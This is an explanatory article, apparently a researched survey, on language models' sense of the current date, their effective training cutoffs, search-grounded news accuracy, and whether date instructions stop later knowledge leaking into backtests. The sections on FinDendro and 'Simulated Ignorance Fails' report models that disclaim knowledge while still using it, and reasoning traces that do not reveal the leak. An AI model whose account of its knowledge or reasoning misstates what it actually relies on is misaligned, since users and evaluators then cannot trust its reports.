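A related error appeared in January 2026, when people asked Google whether 2027 was next year. *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an AI overview correctly gave the current year as 2026, but then said that 2027 was two years away and that next year was 2028. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No" before correcting themselves. Claude's wrong answer included the full date, Thursday 15 January 2026. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

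These models had the date and still answered incorrectly, so neither a training cutoff nor a missing search explains the errors on its own. The yes-or-no form of the question may contribute. A model writes its answer from left to right, so if it starts with "No", it has answered before working anything out. In any text written before 2026, the correct answer to "is 2027 next year" was no, and the models may have learned that answer. This is a guess, but it would also explain why "Is it 2025?" caused trouble.

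### How often search gets the news right

Incidents like these reach the press because they are striking, so they are a poorer guide to how often search products fail than a study by Suzgun and colleagues. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they tested six commercial chatbots on that day's news, with web search switched on.

Each day the researchers collected the top articles from six regional services of BBC News, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service from these articles, each with five options and in the language of the article. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Over the two weeks, each of the six systems answered 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers. All six received each day's questions at the same time, so that none could use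 later coverage than the others.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | English (US and Canada) | French (Africa) | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
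| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Four systems correctly answered more than 90% of questions about events from the previous day or so, well after the models' training cutoffs. Google's two models did very well, although in Kaufman's traces Gemini 3 Pro described real search results as simulated. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored far lower.

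Search accounted for much of this success. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the American and Canadian questions with search turned off, and accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still answered 51 to 61 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing, because many stories concerned people and disputes already covered in their training data.

The researchers then had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 per cent of them, the system had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7 per cent, it had found a source on the same topic with different details and answered from that. Models that retrieved the right source almost always answered correctly, and misreading such a source caused only 49 errors. All three judges agreed on only about half of the cases, so the shares are approximate, but retrieval problems far outnumber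 other causes.

One of the smaller error categories comes closest to a model keeping its stored beliefs despite evidence. In these 123 wrong answers, the model overrode what it retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. They make up 8.2 per cent of the errors, but only about 1 per cent of all answers. Gemini 3 Pro did this more than the others, in 21.2 per cent of its errors, or roughly 28 of its 2,100 answers. These counts exclude cases in which a model internally doubted its search results but still chose the right option.

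Every system performed worst in Hindi. The models could read and write the language well enough, but their searches often returned English pages instead of Hindi reporting. When BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, one model answered 10 per cent after finding an English industry site that gave a figure of 10 to 12 per cent. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions. Part of the gap comes from the mix of stories, since BBC Hindi carries more local news, which the systems also handled badly in other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, adds that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have biased the results towards English.

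The audit would probably have missed the failure that WIRED found. Many of its questions opened with the date, as in "Today is February 10, 2026", which signals that the user wants current news. None of the five answer options was that the event had never happened. The researchers also reached the models through an API, the connection that software developers use, whose search behaviour can differ from that of the consumer apps. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested OpenAI's models through an API, OpenAI objected that such tests do not reproduce the typical ChatGPT experience.

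Multiple choice also makes the models look more accurate. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent with them to about 71 per cent without. Tests of full written answers can show even worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This measure is stricter, since a long answer can be right on the main point and still fail because of one wrong detail.

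## Why working knowledge is older than the cutoff

The knowledge in a model's weights is often older than its stated cutoff. This seemed to be the case when Gemini 3 Pro mistook Kaufman's search results about a second Trump term for satire. Outsiders can't inspect Gemini's training data to find out why, but several smaller models with public training data show a similar lag, and researchers have traced part of it to the data.

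### Old pages in new training data

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated which version of Wikipedia various models knew best. They collected monthly copies of 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every copy. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that gives each successive token a probability of one in ten, for example, has a perplexity of 10. Familiar wording is easier to predict, so the month with the lowest perplexity serves as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

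GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on text from around that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

One cause is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Much of these models' training data comes from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. A snapshot made in 2023 includes pages that nobody has updated for years and old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023.

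Developers can't easily filter this text out by date. *DatedGPT* (2026), which describes models trained on text up to a chosen year, sorts web pages by the date Common Crawl collected them. That keeps later text out of a model's training data, but it leaves in a page from 2016 that the archive collected in 2023.

The other cause is imperfect deduplication. Developers try to remove repeated text from training data, but their programs can miss copies with trivial differences, and each missed copy trains the model on the same old version again. In the training data of a model called FalconRW, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a passage from the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. FalconRW's makers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, so both copies came from elsewhere. In RedPajama's data, an article about the actor Adam Sandler appeared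 ten times.

The Pythia models provide the best evidence that the number of copies matters. The developers trained one version on the Pile, which deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. They trained the other on a deduplicated Pile, and removing the extra copies made that version's effective cutoff for Wikipedia earlier.

Stricter deduplication may not solve the problem. *TiC-LM* (2025), a collection of web text covering more than ten years, removes duplicates only within each month, because comparing different months might delete an updated page in which a few key facts had changed but most of the text had not.

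The lag persists in newer models. To estimate when training data ended, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the perplexity test on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with data to December 2023. The estimates ranged from September 2018 to November 2020, 37 to 63 months too early. A test based on verb tense came much closer. The two results are compatible, since a model can be trained on text from late 2023 and still predict the 2019 version of Wikipedia best.

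### Answers from about 2019

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, but two versions of an article may differ in only a few facts. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested models' knowledge of facts directly, with 20,148 questions built from tables in Wikipedia. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023 and did not mention a date. The researchers compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year, scoring the overlap in words from 0 to 100.

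Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, scored highest when graded against the answers for 2019. The table shows how its largest version scored against the answers for later years, and how two remedies changed the result.

| Llama 2 70B | Score against 2021 answers | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date given | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
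| Prompt names 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers, no date given | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

The last column counts an answer as correct if it was true in any year since 2000. The model often gave an answer that had once been true, but seldom the one that was correct in 2022. Adding the year and five example questions answered as of that year to the prompt raised the 2022 score by more than half. The prompt did not contain the answers to the test questions, so some of the newer facts must already have been in the weights.

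Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, worked about as well. The fine-tuning questions and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model can't simply have memorised the test answers. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not produce the same shift towards 2022. The model seems to have learned to use its more recent knowledge, not just how to format an answer.

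Ordinary post-training did not have this effect. Tülu 2, an assistant built on Llama 2, scored 16.2 against the 2022 answers, slightly below the original model. Even the best score for 2022 was only half the model's score when a correct answer from any year counted. Much of the recent information was either missing from the model or present but still not recalled, and these scores don't distinguish between the two.

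### Missing or outweighed

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) try to separate the causes of outdated answers, using questions about who holds an office. A model may name a former office-holder because the job changed hands after its training ended. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this stale recall, as opposed to confabulation, in which the model names someone who never held the post. If the training text did cover the handover, the model either failed to learn the new name or learned both names and still favours the old one.

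Hossain and colleagues call the last possibility a parametric temporal conflict, "parametric" being a technical word for what lies in the weights. Their definition has two conditions:

- P(old name | question) > P(new name | question)
- P(new name | question with a date) ≫ P(old name | question with a date)

P is the probability that the model assigns to a name as the continuation of the prompt. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but the researchers counted any case in which the new name had the higher probability once the question included a date.

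The cases come from Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. They comprise 8,746 records of handovers between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each outgoing person had served at least 180 days, and any gap or overlap between the two terms was at most 60 days.

One record concerns Deutsche Telekom, where Höttges succeeded Obermann as chief executive on 1 January 2014. The undated question is "Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?" and the dated one might begin "As of 2015, who was...". The probabilities below are invented to show how four different models would be counted.

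| Obermann, no date | Höttges, no date | Obermann, with date | Höttges, with date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Conflict |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 | New name counted as missing |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | New name available, but the date is not enough |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | No problem |

In the top row, Obermann is ahead by three to two when the question has no date, but adding a date puts Höttges ahead by four to one. This multiplies the odds in favour of Höttges by six. His name isn't in the question, so it must have come from the model's weights.

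The result in the second row depends on a filter. Hossain and colleagues kept a record for a given model only if the model gave the new name an average probability of at least about 5 per cent per token as an answer to the dated question. Below that, they treated the fact as absent. Without the filter, a model that had not learned who Höttges was could count as having a conflict because of a tiny difference in probability between two very unlikely names.

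### How often a date brings back the newer name

The researchers tested four open models from three families. All were base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained as assistants. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Records passing the filter | Conflicts among those records | Conflicts resolved by a date | Conflicts resolved by asking for the current fact | Conflicts resolved by patching one layer |
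|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 41.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 27.8% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 15.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% | 19.3% | 81.6% |

Between 4 and 10 per cent of the records that passed the filter showed a conflict, and supplying a date recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of those.

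The researchers identified the conflicts using a dated question that, by definition, resolves all of them, so using the same question to measure recovery would be circular. They measured it with a second wording, which puts "In" and the date before the ordinary question. Some conflicts were not resolved with this wording, which suggests that the two names had been almost equally likely.

Asking for the most up-to-date fact worked much less well than giving a date, especially in the three larger models. The researchers knew to choose a date from the new person's term in office, but someone asking who runs a company today may not know when the job last changed hands. The experiment doesn't show whether giving today's date, long after the model's cutoff, would work as well.

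### Patching one layer

The last column of the table comes from activation patching, which identifies the parts of a model's computation that affect its answer. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers (28 or 32 in these models). Each layer receives a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, adjusts them and passes them on. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt.

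Hossain and colleagues first ran a model on the dated question and saved the final token's activations at one layer. They then ran it on the undated question, replacing the final token's activations at that layer with the saved ones and letting the remaining layers run as normal. If the new name now became more likely than the old one, the saved activations carried enough of the date's effect to change the answer.

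At the best layer for each model, patching flipped the answer in 72 to 85 per cent of the conflicts. It had almost no effect in roughly the first 60 per cent of the layers, then became effective across a block of later ones. For Llama, the best layer was the last. A high rate near the end is not very surprising, because by then the model has done most of the computation that determines its answer.

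A further experiment tested whether the effect was specific to the date. The researchers calculated the average change that a date made to the activations and added a multiple of it to runs without a date. This flipped 29 to 62 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 18 to 31 per cent for a random change of the same size. The date's average change clearly matters more than a random one, but a random change still reversed nearly a third of one model's conflicts, so many of that model's preferences for the old name must be weak.

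The added change also worked in early layers where patching had failed, so the experiments don't identify a single place in the network where the outdated preference is stored.

### How much of the lag this explains

These conflicts account for only a small part of the outdated preferences in the test. With no date in the question, Llama ranked the old name above the new one in 54.0 per cent of all 8,746 records. Adding a date reversed that ranking in 7.3 per cent of the records, so the old name stayed ahead in 46.7 per cent. Since only 33.9 per cent of the records failed the filter, there must be at least 12.8 per cent in which the new name passed but still ranked below the old one when the question included a date, as in the third row of the Deutsche Telekom example. That is nearly twice the 6.8 per cent of all records that passed the filter and counted as conflicts.

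The test is also easier than answering a real question, because it only compares two names. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, putting a date first produced the newer name in 1 to 15 per cent of the conflict cases they tried. Many answers contained no name, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." An assistant would probably do better at producing a name, but the researchers left assistants out because post-training makes it harder to tell what comes from the original weights.

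Some records don't involve the current office-holder. One covers the 2012 handover in France from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande. For models of this age, the right answer to the undated question about who is head of state is Emmanuel Macron, so the test compares two former presidents. The researchers checked all the records automatically against rules, but they hadn't finished a planned check of 200 by hand when they published.

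These results cover one kind of fact in four models of modest size, and they may not apply to prices, laws or software, or to the much larger models behind today's chat products. There is also no good way yet to spot a conflict without already knowing the right answer. The researchers trained a detector to do this, but it did little better than chance, and no better than chance for the smallest model.

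### Does the older fact win because it is more common?

The usual explanation for all these results is that older facts appear more often in the training data. By September 2022, people had been writing about the events of 2019 for more than three years, but about those of August 2022 for only a few weeks. The training text would therefore contain the earlier office-holder's name far more often than the successor's. Zhao and colleagues suspected something like this but did not examine the training data.

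Other research gives the idea some support. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models were more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in their training text. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models did worse on French trivia about recent decades than on historical questions, and suggests that older facts recur in stable sources such as encyclopedias.

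Hossain and colleagues tested the explanation only indirectly. In their three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, recent enough that the new name had little time to accumulate mentions. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had many from 2022 to 2024. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models, which have the same architecture and training data, shared only 38. The researchers think Mistral and Llama may overlap more because their training data is similarly recent, but these two models also had far more conflicts to share.

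Frequency is probably not the only factor. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked models during pretraining and found that they forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned others that appeared ten times or fewer. When a fact appears in training may also matter. One direct test would compare how often each office-holder's name appears in a public training set with the model's preference. Another would track that preference during training, which Hossain and colleagues leave to future work. The two versions of Pythia come closest to an experiment on frequency, but they show its effect on familiar wording, not on answers.

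### Conflict within the weights and conflict with the context

In a parametric temporal conflict, both answers come from the weights. The date in the question doesn't identify the officeholder, so the model has no new evidence to resist. In Karpathy's argument with Gemini, by contrast, he supplied articles that contradicted what the model appeared to assume. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) calls the first kind intra-memory conflict and the second context-memory conflict.

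They created the first kind deliberately by training models on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person attended. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the model's confidence in its answer rose until about layer 40 and then fell. In a copy trained without the contradictions, confidence kept rising. Patching could change the answer here too, but it worked much less well on conflicts about real facts.

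The two kinds of conflict can occur together. A model's weights may contain the office-holders of both 2020 and 2022 while a search result names the one from 2026. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that facts with conflicting versions in the weights were harder to update through the context. If so, search would help least with the facts that change most often.

That finding is in dispute. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) compares it with results from another dataset, MULAN, in which facts that change over time were easier to update than fixed ones. The MULAN results are based on how often the context changes the model's answer, while Marjanović and colleagues used numerical measures of conflict, so the two may not measure the same thing.

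## What models say about their own cutoff

A developer's stated cutoff can be years later than the period a model's knowledge covers best, so a user may prefer to ask the model where its knowledge ends. Models usually reply with a specific month. Researchers have compared these replies with the models' accuracy on questions about dated events, and the cutoffs suggested by the two sometimes differ by more than a year.

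### Measuring a cutoff from answers

Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the term "effective cutoff", measured it with perplexity. Their test needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which outsiders can't get for many commercial models. A behavioural test uses only the model's answers to questions tied to specific dates. Researchers sort the answers by those dates and look for where accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

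In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven for each week. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from news reports, then selected by hand the ones that nobody could have answered before the news broke. This standard allowed a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 but ruled out one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

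Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. An algorithm then divided the timeline into periods with different average scores, adding a division only where the better fit justified the extra complexity. The last large drop in average score is the best estimate of where the model's knowledge ends.

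A model trained to decline questions about events after a certain date will appear to lack information about them, even if its weights contain the answers. Pęzik and colleagues therefore counted refusals separately, but the count doesn't show what answers a model would have given otherwise.

The table gives ten of the models, with the stated cutoffs that Pęzik and colleagues collected.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured drops in score |
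|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
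| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | None | December 2023 | February 2023, July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | None | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4's self-reported cutoff was April 2024, nine months before the stated date. Its scores did not change that month. They averaged 0.93 out of 2 for events from February 2023 until December 2024, then 0.05, so the model was still answering questions about events well after its self-reported cutoff. The gap was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose self-reported cutoff was two years before its measured drop in scores.

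Mistral Medium 3.1 erred the other way, giving a date four months after its last drop. The previous version, Medium 3, had drops in the same two months but gave a date eleven months earlier. If the two models had inferred the date from their own knowledge, their answers should have been about the same.

Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 first trained on text up to early 2023 and received only selective updates after that, but it seems unlikely that so many companies stopped collecting text at once. Instead, the questions may get harder at that point, or the models may share a source that has less text from then on.

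### FinDendro

Financial researchers backtest a model by asking it to predict past prices and comparing its predictions with what happened. The test is meaningless if the model already knows the prices. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stated cutoff, a self-report or an instruction about the date can rule out such prior knowledge.

The FinDendro benchmark contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures (such as inflation and exchange rates), 540 are month-end share prices from 50 large companies, and 333 are monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is always the value as first published, even if it was later revised.

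Each fact appears in three tasks. In the first, for example, the model chooses the inflation figure for June 2023 from 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 per cent. The second task lists each figure twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, so one choice shows both the model's answer and whether it claims to know it. This task has two versions, one worded as recalling the value and the other as predicting it. The third task uses the "predict" wording but opens with an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as the model would on that date.

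A model can get some of these questions right without having memorised the answer. Many figures barely change from month to month, so picking the option closest to last month's value would be correct for 47 per cent of the economic figures and share prices. Qian and colleagues left out the facts that could be guessed this way when measuring knowledge, which reduced the number of numerical facts from 1,893 to 1,007.

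The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78 per cent of months, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would also score well. To prevent this, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months, then averaged the three, so that always answering "unchanged" scores one third. The rate questions and the four-option numerical questions together make up 1,340 controlled facts, with a chance score of about 0.27.

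The rule for the end of a model's knowledge compares recent quarters with how well the model did on 2015 to 2020:

threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − chance)

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above this threshold. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.87 for 2015–2020 has a threshold of 0.27 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.57. Its claims of knowledge end in the last quarter for which it claims to know at least half as often as it does for 2015–2020.

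The first table shows how four models did, using the "recall" wording for the claims.

| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The second gives four kinds of cutoff for the same models.

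| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

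### Claiming too little and claiming too much

GPT-5 placed its cutoff almost perfectly, and its mistakes were about individual facts from before that date. It classed only 38 per cent of the facts as known, although it answered 76 per cent of the controlled ones correctly, and it was right on 61 per cent of those it classed as unknown.

The 38 per cent covers all 2,226 facts and the 76 per cent only the 1,340 controlled ones, so the gap between them is approximate. The comparison is cleaner with only the controlled facts from before GPT-5's measured boundary. GPT-5 disclaimed 46 per cent of these and still got 75 per cent of the disclaimed ones right. After the boundary, it disclaimed every fact and scored 33 per cent, close to chance.

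Some of the 75 per cent must be lucky guesses. If GPT-5 either recognises the right value, with probability p, or picks at random, with a 27 per cent chance of being right, then p + (1 − p) × 0.27 = 0.75, which makes p about 0.66. On this rough estimate, it recognised about two thirds of the values it said it didn't know.

Some of these disclaimers may still be right. A person who is 60 per cent sure of a share price from 2006 would probably call it a guess, and picking a value out of four is easier than producing it unaided. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge is largest for share prices, where GPT-5 answered 59 per cent correctly but claimed to know 5 per cent. GPT-5 may therefore say "I know" only when it is very confident. For a backtest, however, a price the model partly remembers is nearly as much of a problem as one it can recite.

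Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know these facts up to the first quarter of 2023, but its accuracy on them fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, seven quarters earlier. When Qian and colleagues instead set the accuracy threshold a third of the way up from chance, Llama's gap was still six or seven quarters, while GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

Llama did much better on the news questions in LLMLagBench, where its score first dropped in February 2023 and dropped again that September. Its effective cutoff therefore depends heavily on the kind of fact. Its claims to know financial data end at roughly the time of that first drop, so familiarity with a period's news may have led it to claim knowledge of that period's exchange rates. Neither study tested this explanation.

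Two smaller models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, overstated their knowledge more. They claimed to know roughly 70 per cent of the facts but answered 36 or 37 per cent correctly. Developers can't correct self-reported cutoffs by adding a fixed number of months, because some are too early and others too late.

### Why models give the wrong date

A model's training text can't describe that model's release, because people write about a release after it happens. The text does describe earlier models, often with their cutoff dates, and may include conversations in which those models state their cutoffs. When someone asks a new model for its cutoff, an older model's date may be the most familiar answer.

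Claude Sonnet 4 fits this explanation well. Anthropic gave April 2024 as the end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data, and Sonnet 4 later gave the same date for its own. At least one API user also found that Sonnet 4 introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it used the right name in Anthropic's chat product.

Other companies' models show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have stated cutoffs of September 2021 and October 2023, and in Pęzik and colleagues' results at least seven other models gave one of those dates, including Grok 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had good knowledge of events well into 2024, so the October 2023 date they gave is very unlikely to be an estimate based on their own knowledge.

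This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody in these studies searched the training data or removed the older dates to see whether the answer changed. It also doesn't cover every model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave September 2022, which isn't the stated cutoff of any model in that comparison.

The other common explanation is that training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff, because people have had little time to write about them. If a model's estimate of its cutoff depended on how much of the data covered each month, the estimate would be too early.

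Some evidence supports the first half of this argument, that knowledge fades early. For each month it tested, *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked models 20 times how the market had moved afterwards. The measured cutoff was the last month for which a model recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its attempts. Of seven models with stated cutoffs, five had measured cutoffs three to eight months earlier. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, six months before its stated date. Claude Haiku 4.5's was October 2024, although Anthropic trained it on data up to July 2025.

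These results agree with Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, which warns that coverage is thin for anything "rare, recent, or niche" but gives no measurements. An early stop may come from thin coverage, or from the model leaving out events after the date it treats as its cutoff. Jia also found the method somewhat imprecise, since changing how randomly a model chose its words moved one estimated cutoff by four months.

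The claim that models judge their cutoff by how much they know has little support. A few months of sparse training data can't explain why gpt-oss-120b gave a date two years before the measured drop in its knowledge. Llama 3.3 gave a later date than its knowledge would suggest, since its knowledge of financial facts faded in 2021 but it named December 2023. That is the cutoff Meta states, and GPT-4o also gave the cutoff OpenAI states. The simplest explanation for these matches is that the developer taught the model its cutoff in post-training or supplied it in a default prompt.

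### Telling a model to answer from a past date

FinDendro's third task tests whether a date in the prompt can make a model ignore information from after that date. With the "predict" wording and no date, GPT-5 answered that it knew the outcome for 39 per cent of the facts. When the prompt set the date just before the month in question, this fell to 1 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent.

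When asked for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, GPT-5 first replied that it didn't know, then guessed 55.51 dollars, which was correct. When told that the date was 31 December 2020, it gave the same figure as its prediction. In a backtest, that answer would count as a successful forecast.

Llama's claims of prior knowledge fell from 63 per cent to zero and GPT-4o's from 33 to 4, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37 to 46. In the third task, a disclaimer is barely a self-report, because the prompt tells the model to answer as it would have before the outcome was known. GPT-5 followed that part of the instruction but kept using the later knowledge.

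Earlier studies of such instructions had mixed results, depending on the type of question. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that three models switched to the older answer in about 82.5 per cent of direct questions, such as who is president, but in only 19.2 per cent of questions where the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but the models tended to answer 2021, when the Games were held after the pandemic delayed them.

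Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used 477 questions from forecasting competitions. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and compared their forecasts of events that all the models had trained on with their forecasts of events that none had. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both, but it closed 48 per cent of the gap in performance.

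To test whether the later events were simply harder to predict, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered most or all of that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training did not. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leak, because when they had to explain their forecasts, more than 98 per cent of the explanations did not refer to anything after the imposed date.

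The two studies had different results for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. In Gao and colleagues' hidden-cause questions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. In Li and colleagues' forecasts, reasoning models had the larger gaps. The difference may be due to the tasks, because a model can work out that an Olympics planned for 2020 should take place in 2020, but it has no similar rule for working out who won an election.

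In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to "Use only information available before" a date works better than telling it to "Assume today is" that date, and that either instruction works better when placed before the question than after it. FinDendro used the less effective wording, so its results may overstate how badly date instructions fail in general.

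Stronger prompts still leave a lot of leakage. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the later outcome in 20.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 22.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 per cent. They counted every correct answer as a leak, but some may have been good forecasts. GPT-5.4's rate was 49.6 per cent when the imposed date was one day before the event and 7.2 per cent when it was thirty days before.

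In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 restate its imposed cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact before answering. This raised the share of answers consistent with the cutoff from 72 to 89.5 per cent on questions about whether a historical event had happened. Fine-tuning can have a larger effect, as when Ding and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to criticise answers that used later facts and its leakage fell from 76.8 per cent to under 1 per cent.

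A date in the prompt strongly affects which parts of its training data a model draws on. Jia gave models real economic data with the date shifted by five and a half years and asked for market forecasts. Claude Haiku 4.5's pessimism followed the false dates. The difference in pessimism between crisis months and calm ones was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by the false dates than by the true ones. Gemini 3 rejected a true date in 2025, but the models Jia tested readily accepted false dates from years covered by their training data.

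### False belief, learned phrase or poor access

A model that misstates its cutoff may have a false belief about it, may be repeating a phrase it has picked up, or may have poor access to what it knows. These explanations should lead to different behaviour. A model that believed its knowledge ended in September 2021 should be reluctant to answer questions about 2022 and 2023, while one that had only learned to say "September 2021" could answer them as usual.

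gpt-oss-120b behaved in the second way. Up to September 2023 it refused only 5.9 per cent of the questions, including those about events up to two years after its self-reported cutoff. Grok 3 also kept its high score for more than a year past the date it gave. For these models the date looks like a learned phrase. They assert it when someone asks, but they don't take it for granted in other answers.

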